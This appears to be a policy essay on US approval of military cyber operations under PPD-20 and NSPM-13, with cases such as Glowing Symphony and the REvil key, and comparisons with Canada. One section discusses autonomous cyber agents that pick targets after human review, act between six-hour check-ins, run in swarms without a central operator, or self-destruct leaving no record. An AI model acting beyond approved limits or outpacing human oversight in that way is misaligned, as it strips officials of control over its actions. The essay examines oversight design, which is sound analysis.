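The command's view of the delay is less clear than later accounts suggest. It wrote that the time spent on objections "prevented" it from doing something, now blacked out, "as originally designed". In the same assessment, it wrote that the settlement had "accounted for equities" while preserving the timing needed for "the desired effect". Both statements can be true if the original plan was larger or earlier than necessary. CyberScoop emphasises the first and reports that cabinet-level talks delayed some missions. Frustration with the process later helped motivate the Trump administration to change the approval rules in 2018. Yet the command itself had recommended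 testing the new ways of resolving objections before anyone considered delegating more authority.

Some of the trouble came from poor coordination rather than conflicting interests. In an after-action briefing dated 22 November, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) judged that its procedures for checking operations against those of other agencies had been "too immature" to work. It had already adopted the recommended remedy, a standard script for its operations centre. Its later *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes the checks as working well from day to day but restricting regional commanders unnecessarily, even when a commander had already had a target vetted. The command also admitted that its communication with other agencies had been adequate during planning but had "waned during execution". This matters for diplomats, who may need to answer an angry ally while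 the operation is still going on.

The benefits are as uncertain as the losses, and officials had to risk a quarrel with allies for a gain that nobody could measure well even afterwards. Cyber Command concluded that the operation had used up ISIS's time and resources and disrupted its media, at least temporarily. Martelle cites research by Audrey Alexander of George Washington University, who found that English-language extremist activity on Twitter fell markedly from November 2016 and did not recover before the study period ended in April 2017. But ISIS was also losing territory, and many of its cameramen and editors had been killed. Evan Kohlmann, a private researcher, told the Post that one would expect less propaganda even without a cyber operation.

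### Law enforcement

Investigators want to know who committed a crime and to prove it in court. A server may hold their best evidence, such as chat logs, payment records and the addresses from which the suspects connected. If the military wipes the server, it can destroy that evidence. If it alters the server, the evidence becomes easier to challenge, because a defence lawyer can ask which files the suspect wrote and which ones the military changed.

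An informant inside a criminal group may also come under suspicion if a military operation disables the group's servers soon after the informant learns where they are. Suspects who realise that someone is inside their network may flee or cancel a trip to a country where the police are waiting for them.

The FBI and prosecutors can foresee these problems if they know the target. The military would need to learn whether investigators have already copied the evidence, whether an informant is in danger and when arrests are due. It should also ask whether the server holds anything victims need. In a ransomware attack, criminals scramble a victim's files and demand money for the key that restores them. If a military team wiped the gang's server too early, it could destroy the only copy of the key.

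In July 2021, the FBI withheld a decryption key from victims of a ransomware attack for nearly three weeks. REvil, a Russia-based ransomware gang, had attacked Kaseya, a Florida software company, early that month and through it reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses worldwide. A foreign partner of the United States had secretly hacked the gang's servers, probably to collect intelligence, and obtained the key (Lawfare's *REvil Is Down—For Now*). The FBI withheld it because it was planning to disrupt the gang and did not want to reveal that anyone had access to the servers.

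Tech Newsday's *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking* (2021) reports that REvil went offline on 13 July, before the FBI could carry out its plan, and that the bureau released the key on 21 July. Schools and hospitals were among the victims. The Democratic chairwoman and the senior Republican of the House Oversight Committee (2021) complained in a letter that the delay might have cost victims millions of dollars and asked the FBI to justify it.

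The FBI offered two explanations. Bryan Vorndran, the head of its cyber division, told the House Oversight Committee in November that a slower operation against the gang might protect more people in the long run. He also said that criminals had written the decryption software, so the FBI had to test it repeatedly in case it opened new security holes in the victims' computers. FBI director Christopher Wray had given similar reasons to the U.S. Senate in September.

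Testing may explain some of the delay, perhaps including the eight days after the gang disappeared, when there was less left to protect. When a senator asked whether the key had not been ready, Wray declined to discuss an open investigation. The public record therefore does not show how many days the FBI spent on safety checks and how many on secrecy.

Representative Jim Langevin found the argument for secrecy weak even on its own terms. SC Magazine's *Langevin to FBI* reports his comparison with a burning building, which nobody would leave to burn even if the police feared that firefighters would spoil the evidence of arson. The FBI's best reply is that the criminals were likely to attack again. Chris Inglis, the National Cyber Director, said that acting immediately might have let them escape, leaving later victims unprotected.

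The fear of tipping off the gang looks less justified in hindsight. As far as Lawfare could tell, REvil noticed neither the original intrusion at the time nor the Post's September report about it. Later operations drove the gang offline. But officials holding the key in July could not have counted on the gang's carelessness. They also had some reason to think waiting was tolerable, since a government assessment had found less harm than they first feared, according to a Post report quoted in *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2021).

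The agencies made this decision together. Wray said that such decisions were made "as a group", and Inglis, whose office did not yet exist in July, read the record as showing a consensus. But agreement among agencies did not ensure a fair balance of interests, because the businesses that bore the losses from the delay did not know there was a decision to influence. When asked whether the FBI had estimated those losses, Vorndran said he was not prepared to answer. Anyone who asks the military to hold off to protect a case should have to estimate the losses from waiting and say when the request expires.

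### Sanctions and indictments

A department can also lose the chance to use its own tools. In *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare*, Friedman describes how the Treasury and the Justice Department became regular participants in American cyber policy after North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about 70 per cent of the company's computers. The Treasury can cut hackers off from the financial system, and the Justice Department can indict them, which names them publicly and exposes them to arrest if they travel. Friedman, a former federal prosecutor and Treasury official, argues that these measures work best alongside diplomacy and military operations.

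The military can help by gaining access to a gang's server, which may reveal who is behind its aliases and where it keeps its money. The Treasury can then sanction those people, and prosecutors can charge them. The military can also attack the gang's computers at the same time as its funds are frozen, so that the gang cannot easily pay for replacements.

If Cyber Command attacks a ransomware gang before the Treasury acts, the gang may move its money. A detailed indictment may also show hackers how the government found them and prompt them to close the access that Cyber Command was relying on. In the Kaseya case, police in Poland arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, whom the FBI held responsible for the attack, and the Justice Department also charged a Russian, Yevgeniy Polyanin. Vasinskyi's arrest shows why suspects' travel matters, since American investigators have little hope of reaching them inside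 Russia.

Friedman thinks that sanctions and indictments make hacking harder for hostile states and disrupt the networks involved, but he does not claim that they stop it. This more limited benefit is hard to measure. In November 2021, Vorndran said that the FBI had seen no recent fall in ransomware attacks from Russia, though it knew of at best about a fifth of intrusions. The military should therefore not assume that a planned indictment is always worth more than an immediate disruption.

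The departments may also be less able to speak up than they were. Friedman cites the 2025 annual report of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to review cyber policy. The commission found the first measurable decline in the government's cyber capacity since 2019 and attributed it to reduced resources, the downgrading of some offices and the dismantling of coordination bodies. An agency with too few staff to read a proposal in time will not object to it, and the military could mistake that silence for consent.

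### When software finds the system first

In each of these cases, officials knew roughly which system was at stake before they decided what to do. They knew about the forum, had a count of the countries that hosted ISIS material, and knew whose key they held. An autonomous agent may choose its targets after officials have finished deliberating.

Suppose an autonomous agent has orders to find and disable extremist forums. The CIA's forum would look like an excellent target because the CIA built it to pass as an extremist forum, and a more convincing disguise would make an attack more likely. A human operator might make the same mistake, but has colleagues, a commander and perhaps a list of contacts to consult first.

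Human teams faced a milder form of this problem in 2016. U.S. Cyber Command's after-action briefing discusses "aim points of opportunity", meaning targets that come up during an operation. The teams had proposed passing some of these targets to allies, but the briefing left open whether an ally's own checks would protect American interests. Even the shared plan was hard to keep current. On 9 November, participants were using version 13 of a checklist that the operations centre had already replaced with version 14.

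Software would leave less time to notice such problems. Glowing Symphony's teams had to send headquarters a routine update every six hours, with separate rules for disagreements and calls to stop. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run in the British test took less than six hours, so an agent of similar ability could take over some networks between routine updates. Deeks cites proposals for swarms of agents that would attack without any central command, which might leave no single operator to warn.

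An agent could also confuse other agencies of its own government. If the NSA sees unfamiliar software on a computer it is watching, it may assume the software belongs to a rival and abandon the machine. FBI investigators who find the same software on a victim's network may spend weeks investigating it as part of the crime. If self-destructing agents like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE leave no record, prosecutors will struggle to show a court what the software changed, and diplomats to tell an ally what happened on its territory.

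Programmers could instruct an agent to stop when it meets something unexpected. They could also give it a list of systems to avoid, though adversaries would want to steal that list. Neither measure would be enough to protect the forum. The CIA might refuse to put the forum on any list, and the agent would find nothing unexpected about it because it looked like other extremist websites. If the agent did stop and ask, its question would go to a duty officer at Cyber Command, who might not know that the forum belonged to the CIA.

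## How the United States has approved military cyber operations since 2012

Since 2012, the United States has had two main sets of rules on which departments to consult before a cyber operation and who can stop it. President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. President Donald Trump replaced it in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which moved more of the decisions to the Secretary of Defense.

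Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the top-secret PPD-20 in 2013, so its procedures are public. NSPM-13 is still classified, and even Congress had trouble obtaining it. Public knowledge of it comes from a Pentagon lawyer's speech, a former national security adviser's memoir and officials who spoke to reporters. Many of these people had a stake in keeping the rules or changing them.

### Which operations PPD-20 covered

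The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, as PPD-20 was titled, divided cyber effects operations into two types:

- A defensive cyber effects operation took place outside the US government's networks and protected American national interests against an imminent threat, an attack in progress or other malicious cyber activity.
- An offensive cyber effects operation was any other operation meant to cause effects outside those networks, apart from intelligence collection and network defence.

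Wiping a rented server would therefore have been defensive if done to stop an attack the server was running, but offensive if done a month later as punishment. The review did not cover network defence, meaning work on a system by its owner or with the owner's consent.

Intelligence collection was also mostly exempt from the review for effects operations. The drafters thought the government already had effective procedures for spying through computer networks, so they left those procedures alone. They defined collection broadly, to include gathering information for future operations and taking steps to avoid detection, even if those steps changed something on the target system. An NSA team could break into a foreign network, map it, hide its tracks and stay for years without going through the review, but it would have needed the review to shut the network down.

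An autonomous agent ordered to find and disable a target could cross this boundary in a single run. It may go from finding the target to disabling it within seconds, leaving officials no natural point at which to start the second review. They would have to apply the stricter rules from the beginning.

The White House directive also exempted the "simple transit of data or commands" through networks that the transit did not affect. This made sense for ordinary internet traffic, which passes through many networks on its way to a target. The exemption would probably not cover an agent that copies itself onto a water company's computer and works from there, because the agent has to alter that computer to run on it.

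### When the president had to decide

Under PPD-20, the president had to approve any cyber operation, even collection, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These consequences were loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, serious harm to American foreign policy and serious economic impact on the country. An operation that only deleted a few files in Germany could still have needed the president's approval if it was likely to seriously harm American foreign policy.

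The head of the department proposing an operation judged whether it met any of these tests. For military operations, this was usually the Secretary of Defense, who therefore decided whether to take the Pentagon's own proposal to the president. The tests also left much to judgement. McGhee, discussing the same phrase as a measure of attacks on the United States, asked how extensive a disruption had to be, how long it had to last and when the consequences had to appear. PPD-20 does not specify any of these.

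Two other rules could require a decision by the president. Operations likely to cause effects inside the United States needed presidential approval, except in some emergencies. The government also had to obtain consent from any country where it expected to cause effects, unless the president had already approved a military action that allowed operations without consent, the president waived consent on the advice of senior officials from the departments, or the United States was defending itself under international law. In cases of self-defense, it would notify the country afterwards.

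The president did not have to approve each cyber operation in a war. Once the president had approved a military action that included such operations, and the agencies had coordinated it, commanders could act within its limits. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020), Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that American forces in Iraq used cyber and space capabilities in 2017 to disrupt communications with the enemy's main command post. The enemy moved to backup sites that the Americans had not known about, which exposed its command network to physical strikes. Ney used the example to show how useful such operations had become, but the operation took place while PPD-20 was still in force.

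### From proposal to decision

According to McGhee, commanders used the Pentagon's review and approval process for cyber operations (RAPCO) when they needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president and no execute order already authorised the operation. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a manual for the process in October 2013. It covered putting a cyber tool in place, using it for the first time and continuing to use it.

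Consider again the rented server in an allied country. Under PPD-20, a proposal to break in and wipe it would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. Military planners make all reasonable efforts to identify the attacker, the server's owner and location, and anyone else whom the operation might affect.
2. They check the plan with other agencies, partly under a 2007 agreement between the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. They also consult the State Department and the CIA's station chief in the host country.
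3. If a department raises a policy question that the planners cannot settle, it goes to the Cyber Operations Policy Working Group, which the National Security Council's staff ran. The group could discuss policy but did not direct operations.
4. Disputes that remain go to a more senior interagency committee, then to the departments' deputy heads, then to the cabinet members.
5. The Secretary of Defense decides, unless the operation needs the president's approval.

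The officials in these meetings had to consider what intelligence the government would gain or lose, how the target might retaliate, how other countries would react, how the operation would affect the stability of the internet, and whether it would encourage other states to do the same. The drafters wanted each policy decision to be broad enough, and to include enough reasoning, to guide later proposals with the same risks.

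The second step would be harder with an agent that finds its own route. Planners would have to restrict the agent to certain countries or consult far more officials than they do for a human team.

### Complaints about delay

Formally, the deputies, the cabinet members and the president could all overrule an agency's objection, although McGhee complained that a single agency could stop an operation. In Operation Glowing Symphony, objections went up to cabinet level and the operation went ahead.

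PPD-20 did not, however, set a deadline for settling disputes. It gave officials between one and six months to produce various plans and guides, but it didn't limit how long an agency could take to object or a committee could take to respond. An agency that opposed an urgent operation could therefore block it by prolonging the dispute until the target had moved.

McGhee wanted fewer people in the review. He suggested that the president or the Secretary could approve a list of cyber capabilities in advance and widen the list of countries where commanders could use them. He also reported that some agencies had begun using other legal authorities to get the same results with fewer restrictions. If that was common, strict review may have led agencies to conduct some operations without the reviewers' knowledge.

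Others made similar complaints after the rules changed. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said the State Department had taken a long time to agree to joint operations (CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*). Mark Montgomery, a former Republican Senate aide who helped write cyber legislation in 2018, said decisions had been very slow. Neither gave figures for how long reviews took or how many operations the reviews stopped.

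The best-known complaint is from John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser when NSPM-13 was issued, who wrote in his memoir that the interagency process was "frozen solid". CyberScoop has used the phrase to describe two different problems, the approval of operations and the fight over the new rules. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* quotes Bolton's claim that the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies wanted a "stranglehold" on the Pentagon. But he added that the Pentagon wanted no oversight from anyone, including the White House, and that its all-or-nothing approach infuriated the other departments.

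### The emergency route

PPD-20 allowed the Secretary of Defense to order an "emergency cyber action" when there was no time to ask the president. The conditions were strict:

- The action had to be necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or lasting national damage to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or the military's mission.
- Network defence and law enforcement had to be inadequate or too slow.
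- The action had to be non-lethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to have significant consequences.
- The Secretary had to coordinate with the other departments if practicable, or notify them as soon as possible afterwards, and report to the president.

The third condition barred the Secretary from using this route for the most dangerous operations, however little time was left. The route was useful for smaller actions that needed the president's approval for another reason, such as effects inside the United States, which had to meet further conditions. An intruder quietly copying files would rarely have justified an emergency action, so the Secretary could have used this route to wipe the rented server within half an hour only if much more than those files had been at stake.

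McGhee objected that even in an emergency, several agencies had to coordinate before anyone could conclude that existing defences would not be enough. But the text of PPD-20 required coordination only "when practicable". McGhee was either describing how officials applied the rule or reading it more strictly than its drafters intended.

The departments were also to write criteria and procedures for responding to less serious but persistent malicious activity, and submit them to the president. Any response had to use the minimum action needed and be unlikely to have significant consequences. This plan was an early form of preclearance, six years before NSPM-13. It is unclear from the public record whether the departments ever finished the criteria.

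### What NSPM-13 delegated

In the most informative official description of NSPM-13, a single sentence in his speech, Ney said it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. He added that Pentagon lawyers check each operation against both the memorandum and the president's specific authorisations. This suggests that the president approves a mission, for instance against a particular adversary, and its limits, and the Secretary then approves operations within those limits.

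Other accounts fit that reading. Gary Corn, who was Cyber Command's general counsel until 2019, told CyberScoop that the Pentagon could decide on certain operations without returning to the White House each time. Sean Plankey, who had worked at the command and on Trump's National Security Council staff, said that NSPM-13 contained "checks and balances" and did not let the Pentagon act alone. Grant Schneider, then the federal government's chief information security officer, called it "far more streamlined" but said there was still a deliberative interagency process (WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*).

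CyberScoop reported that by 2022 the Pentagon was used to consulting the State Department and the White House only through a pro forma briefing at the start of an operation. This is compatible with what is described above if the other departments have most of their influence when the president sets the mission and little afterwards. No public source specifies which adversaries or countries the delegations cover, what degree of damage still requires the president's approval, or when a delegation expires.

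Ney said that the lawyers who review an operation ask what it is for, where the target is, what the target system does and how the operators will get into it. They also ask what the operation will do to the system and whether it will harm civilians or public services. They then check that the president or Congress has authorised the operation, that it is not a covert action needing separate approval, and that it respects Americans' rights and international law.

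Free speech can be one of the harder questions, for example when the military wants to stop a foreign government from posting messages to American voters under false American names. The First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive information as well as to speak, so the lawyers consider whether the operation targets the foreign actors rather than their opinions, and whether it can avoid treating messages differently based on their content. Ney believed the military could conduct such an operation lawfully.

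This is a serious check, but it happens inside the Defense Department and concerns the law. A lawyer could consider all of these questions without learning that the CIA ran the target website or that the FBI planned to arrest its users the following week. The lawyer also can't know exactly how a software agent will get in if the agent will work that out later.

### The 2022 revision

The State Department and other agencies thought NSPM-13 put the military's priorities ahead of theirs and took too little account of diplomacy, human rights and the private companies whose equipment the military often uses in its operations. In early 2022, President Joe Biden's White House began a review intended to reduce the Pentagon's authority.

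Much of the argument was about third-party notification, meaning whether and how to tell a country before entering its networks to stop someone else's attack. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command and the NSA, warned Congress that significant changes could affect the command's work. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that allies, especially France, did not understand the limits of American strategy. They also worried that an operation on their territory could drag them into a dispute with the target.

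Michael Daniel, who had coordinated cyber policy in Obama's White House, told CyberScoop that more departments and more senior officials should review an operation when it carried more diplomatic risk, did more damage or was more likely to set a precedent. Corn did not object to notifying other countries in all cases, but worried that case-by-case decisions by the National Security Council would defeat the purpose of delegating. Daniel's scheme would not necessarily require such decisions for low-risk operations, so the two positions are partly compatible. Someone would still have to decide which operations are low-risk, and under PPD-20 the department that wanted to act had largely held that power.

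In May 2022, the negotiators reached a first agreement that gave the State Department more say over notifications. The department kept pressing for more, but by November the Pentagon had retained most of its authority. A senior official told CyberScoop about two concessions: the Pentagon would have to give the White House details of planned operations well in advance, and other agencies could challenge operations through a "documented dispute resolution process".

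The first concession would help the State Department only if the White House passed on the details in time. The value of the second depends on who settles the dispute and whether the operation has to wait, but the official explained neither. If the operation can go ahead during the dispute, the State Department might win its argument after the military has wiped the server. A written record would at least show a later investigator who objected and why.

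The revision was then awaiting Biden's signature, and it is unclear whether he signed it or how much of it still applies. The table compares PPD-20 with what is publicly known about NSPM-13.

| Question | PPD-20, 2012 to 2018 | NSPM-13, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Commanders, through RAPCO if no execute order applies | Commanders; the current internal procedure is unclear |
| Who reviews? | The Pentagon and the other departments with a stake | The Pentagon and its lawyers, with a shorter interagency process |
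| Who may object? | Other departments, up to cabinet level, with no deadline | Other departments, through a documented process if the 2022 revision took effect |
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Defense in many cases; the president if significant consequences are likely | The Secretary within the limits of the delegation; otherwise presumably the president |
| What happens in an emergency? | The Secretary may order a limited defensive action and report it afterwards | Not public; delegated authority may make a separate route unnecessary |

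### Agentic AI and the plan to revisit the rules

The second Trump administration signalled early that it might change the rules again. At her confirmation hearing in May 2025, Katie Sutton, the nominee for the Pentagon's cyber policy post, promised to reassess the policies for offensive cyber operations, including NSPM-13 (The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*). She argued that the United States could not deter its adversaries by defence alone and wanted to make more use of AI (Defense One's *Could striking first in cyber be new Pentagon policy?*, 2025).

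Before the White House published its cyber strategy, DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* cited four people familiar with the matter who said officials would re-examine several policies as part of carrying out the strategy. These were NSPM-13, the rules for responding to major cyber incidents at home, and the rules for protecting critical infrastructure.

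In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on 6 March 2026, the White House promised to rapidly adopt agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Because the promise covers disruption, it could include autonomous cyber effects operations, but the strategy does not explain who would approve them.

The Trump administration's cyber strategy has about three pages of substance, against roughly 34 in Biden's 2023 strategy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it leaves the details to later executive actions. The National Cyber Director had said an action plan would accompany the strategy, but none did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The Service also found it unclear whether the administration would ask Congress for new authority to conduct offensive operations.

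Several presidential memorandums followed, but none is publicly known to have replaced NSPM-13. In June, Trump told national security agencies to speed up their development, purchase and use of AI, as ExecutiveGov reported. A week later he signed NSPM-12, whose number makes it easy to mistake for a predecessor of the 2018 NSPM-13. It covers the protection of the government's own national security systems and replaced two older directives on that subject (HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*).

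In August, Trump signed another memorandum, which lets vetted companies take part in government-supervised operations against criminal groups. The law firm Wiley compared it with NSPM-13 in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) without mentioning any replacement for those 2018 rules. The government did not appear to have announced one by early December 2026, but it may have changed the classified text without saying so.

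If NSPM-13 still applies, the basic rules for approving an autonomous cyber operation date from 2018, before the military had agents like those it is now testing. A Secretary of Defense might be able to approve such an agent under an existing delegation if its targets and effects stayed within the delegation's limits. The government has not made public whether the "well-defined authorities" restrict how much the software may decide for itself.

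### Whether delegation worked better

In 2019, Schneider said that the new system had produced "operational success" and was much faster than the old one. Schneider worked for the National Security Council and had information that outsiders lack, but gave no numbers. WorkScoop mentions one reported success, in which Cyber Command took a Russian troll farm offline around the 2018 midterm elections. In 2022, a person briefed on the negotiations told CyberScoop that the command's quick action against Russian hackers during the war in Ukraine had strengthened the case for delegation.

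These examples suggest that the military could act quickly under NSPM-13. They do not show that it would have been too slow under PPD-20, because a president who cared about an election or a major war could have approved a mission in advance under either system. They also do not show how much the operations harmed the other departments' interests. Defenders of PPD-20 similarly lack public data on how many harmful operations its reviews prevented.

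A fair comparison would need records of every proposal under both systems, including those that officials rejected or commanders withdrew. Each record should show when preparation, review and execution began and ended, because an operation might be faster because of better tools rather than quicker approval. It should also show who objected, what changed as a result, and whether the target escaped during the delay or officials used the time to correct a mistake. Researchers would also have to interview commanders, who may not have requested operations they expected officials to refuse.

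Researchers would then have to compare similar operations, because the mix of operations may have changed after 2018. Turning off a propaganda site in a war zone, for example, is easier to approve than disabling a server in an allied country. Even then, the new approval rules would be only one possible cause of any improvement, because Cyber Command was also gaining experience and Congress changed the law on military cyber operations in the same month that Trump issued NSPM-13.

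The outcomes would have to include harm to other departments, such as lost intelligence sources, spoiled prosecutions and allies who stopped cooperating. The affected agencies should help count these losses, since Cyber Command may never hear of them. Some would appear only months later, so a report written 30 days after an operation would omit them.

Rare damage is especially hard to detect. If one operation in 50 seriously damages another department's work, and each operation carries the same independent risk, the chance of seeing no such damage in 20 operations is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. Officials could therefore conclude from 20 operations without serious damage that the danger was negligible. They would need about 150 such operations to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 50.

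Some of the data may already exist in classified files. PPD-20 required departments that conducted cyber effects operations to report to the president every year on the operations' use and effectiveness. It is not publicly known whether NSPM-13 kept that requirement. If it did, officials with access to both sets of reports could begin a comparison, though departments reporting on their own operations might leave out much of the damage to others.

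## How to design a review that hears each agency in time

PPD-20 gave departments the right to object but set no deadline for settling their objections, so an agency could get its way by prolonging a dispute. A government can prevent this and still hear every agency. It has to decide which operations go to review, who is told about them and what each proposal must contain. It also needs rules on how long agencies have to answer, how to treat silence, who settles disputes and who can stop an operation already under way. These rules differ between Canada, Japan and a new American law enforcement programme, and far more is public about the rules than about their results.

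### Why unanimity stalls

The simplest rule is that every agency must agree to an operation. This gives each agency a veto, which protects an agency that cannot explain its objection. The CIA, for example, could block an attack on an extremist forum without telling other officials that the CIA ran it.

Even if each agency objects only occasionally, together they can hold up many proposals. Suppose that six agencies review every proposal and that each objects to 10 per cent of them, independently of the others. The chance that no agency objects is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent, so about 47 per cent of proposals meet at least one objection. Commanders would find almost half of their proposals held up, even though each agency approves nine in ten and may consider itself cooperative.

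The share of proposals that stall could range from 10 per cent, if all six agencies always objected to the same ones, to 60 per cent, if no two agencies ever did. The true figure would probably be below 47 per cent because real objections would overlap to some degree. An operation on an ally's server, for example, tends to worry both the State Department and the FBI. Consulting only three agencies would cut the 47 per cent to 27 per cent, but the other three would lose their chance to warn of harm.

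Some of these objections would be sound, and a review that stopped many bad operations would be working as intended. But an agency with a veto never has to persuade anyone, so it is hard to tell its sound objections from the rest.

### Which operations go to review

Officials who have to review every operation spend their time on trivial cases and may miss a dangerous one. But if they review only some, the agency that wants to act is often the one that decides which.

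In Canada, the foreign minister's role in approving a cyber operation depends on the operation's purpose. The Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) governs the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the country's signals intelligence agency. An active operation interferes with a foreign person, group or state for reasons of international affairs, defence or security. The defence minister can authorise one only if the foreign minister has requested or consented to it. For a defensive operation, which helps protect federal systems or others the government has designated as important, the defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister. These rules were still in force in June 2026, and Parliament had not amended the Act since August 2019.

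The Canadian military's own cyber operations go through a different authorisation process. A witness told parliamentarians, in an answer published by openparliament.ca, that the government or Cabinet authorises these operations as part of a mission.

Giving diplomats less say over defensive operations makes sense if these are more urgent and less provocative than active ones, but it works badly when an agency can label the same operation as either. *Communications Security Establishment’s Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*, a review by Canada's independent National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), examined the rules as they stood in the Act's first year and found no threshold separating a pre-emptive defensive operation from an active one. If CSE chose the wrong label, the foreign ministry might have too little involvement.

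The government rejected the recommendation to set a threshold. In a reply that NSIRA also published, it said that CSE did not conduct pre-emptive defensive operations and that the Act was already clear. A defensive operation can begin before anyone has broken into a protected system, but the threat to that system must be credible.

Suppose hackers are using a rented server to attack companies in Europe. On the government's reading, CSE would have to treat wiping that server as an active operation, but could treat it as defensive once it had credible evidence that the hackers also threatened a Canadian ministry. The country that hosts the server might be just as angry in both cases, so an operation's purpose is a poor guide to the diplomatic harm it could cause.

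PPD-20's test of likely consequences was better in this respect, although its terms were vague. Officials applying such a test to an autonomous agent would have to consider everything the agent could do within its limits, because they would not know which steps it would take.

### What a proposal must contain

Ministers can approve operations one at a time or approve a whole class in advance. Canada's CSE Act allows an authorisation to cover classes of activities for up to a year. The defence minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the activities are proportionate and that other means could not reasonably achieve the objective. CSE told NSIRA that broad approvals gave it the flexibility to make the most of opportunities.

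The first authorisations were very broad. NSIRA found that nearly any activity in cyberspace could fit into one of the approved classes, and that the authorisations typically described the target only as a "foreign actor". CSE's applications to the minister gave more specific examples. But only the authorisations had legal force, so the examples did not limit what CSE could do.

This makes the foreign minister's veto weaker than it looks. The minister consents to a class of active operations, perhaps once a year. When CSE later plans a particular operation in that class, the foreign ministry writes an assessment of the risk to foreign policy, which counts as consultation, not approval. A minister who has consented to disrupting hackers' infrastructure may have no formal veto when CSE chooses to disrupt a server in Germany.

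The ministry's assessment also depends on what CSE tells it. NSIRA found that CSE had left critical information out of the material it sent. Some relevant details appeared only in a later planning document, which lower-ranking managers approved. CSE disagreed with the resulting recommendation, replying that the ministry was satisfied with the information and received more whenever it asked. Both accounts could be true if the ministry's diplomats did not ask for the missing details because they did not know about them.

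NSIRA's later *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* looked at the operations themselves, with four in-depth case studies. It concluded that the operations it examined were lawful and that CSE had improved its planning. But CSE's applications still lacked information the minister needed for a fully informed decision. For example, they did not clearly explain how an operation could lead to intelligence collection under a separate authorisation.

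A standard form would make such omissions easier to notice. For an autonomous agent, the form should list the countries and kinds of network it may enter, the worst damage it could do, how long it will run and whether anyone can stop it. If the planners cannot fill in one of these items, the reviewers should know that before they consider the rest.

### Who hears about it

Telling more agencies about a proposal reveals more conflicts but increases the risk of a leak. In Canada, NSIRA found that CSE and the foreign ministry were governing active operations without input from other departments responsible for national priorities, such as Public Safety Canada and the Department of National Defence. The government replied that it already consulted every department whose mandate might overlap with a planned active operation.

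That works only if the planners can tell whose mandate is involved. They would probably think of the police if the target were a criminal gang, but they might not if it were a foreign spy service renting a server from the gang, even though the police might have an informant in the gang.

One alternative is a small clearing office with access to each agency's list of sensitive systems. Planners would submit their targets, and the office would tell them only whether there was a conflict and, if so, whom to call. Most officials would never learn whose operation was at risk. But a single spy in the office could steal every agency's list, so an agency might leave its most valuable sources off its own. The office also could not check targets that an autonomous agent had yet to choose, although it could warn planners away from whole networks.

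### Deadlines and silence

CSE's framework gives the Canadian foreign ministry five business days to assess an operation, so a proposal sent on a Friday morning might not come back until the following Friday. That is workable for an operation that takes weeks to prepare, but it would be too slow to help against an intrusion that lasts 15 hours.

Canada handles urgent decisions at ministerial level by letting the foreign minister consent to active operations orally and confirm the consent in writing as soon as feasible. The Act's emergency authorisations do not cover cyber operations. Those authorisations let the defence minister skip the approval of the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official who reviews intelligence collection, and cyber operations do not need that approval anyway.

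A government could set two deadlines, such as five days for an ordinary proposal and two hours for an urgent one. The shorter deadline would require each agency to keep an official on duty who could speak for it. Planners would have an incentive to call everything urgent, so someone else should decide which deadline applies. That person should also decide when the clock starts, because planners could start it with a vague proposal and let the time run out, while a reviewing agency could delay it indefinitely by asking for more information.

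An agency may also miss the deadline. Suppose each of the six agencies in the earlier example fails to answer 10 per cent of proposals in time, whether or not it would have objected. If silence counts as an objection, a proposal goes ahead only when all six agencies answer and agree. The chance of that is (0.9 × 0.9)^6, or about 28 per cent, so 72 per cent of proposals stall.

If silence counts as consent, about 57 per cent of proposals go ahead. That includes nearly 4 per cent of all proposals that go ahead only because an agency that would have objected did not answer in time. These could be some of the worst cases, because officials need longest for the proposals that are hardest to understand and are most likely to miss the deadline on them.

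The default when an agency does not answer could depend on the possible damage. Silence might count as consent when the military wants to block network traffic for an hour and can easily undo the action. When it wants to wipe a server in an allied country, silence could instead trigger a call to a more senior official at the agency, who would have a short time to reply before the decision went to a referee.

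### Veto, hearing or appeal

An agency that objects in time may have the power to block the operation, a right to make its case, or a right to appeal. The table compares the three.

| Rule | What happens after an objection | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The operation waits until the agency agrees | An agency can protect a secret without revealing it | One agency can delay indefinitely |
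| Right to be heard by a deadline | The official in charge considers the objection and may overrule it | Everyone knows when the decision is due | An official who wants the operation can ignore good advice |
| Appeal to a named referee | Someone outside both agencies decides by a set time | Neither agency judges its own case | The referee may be unavailable or know too little |

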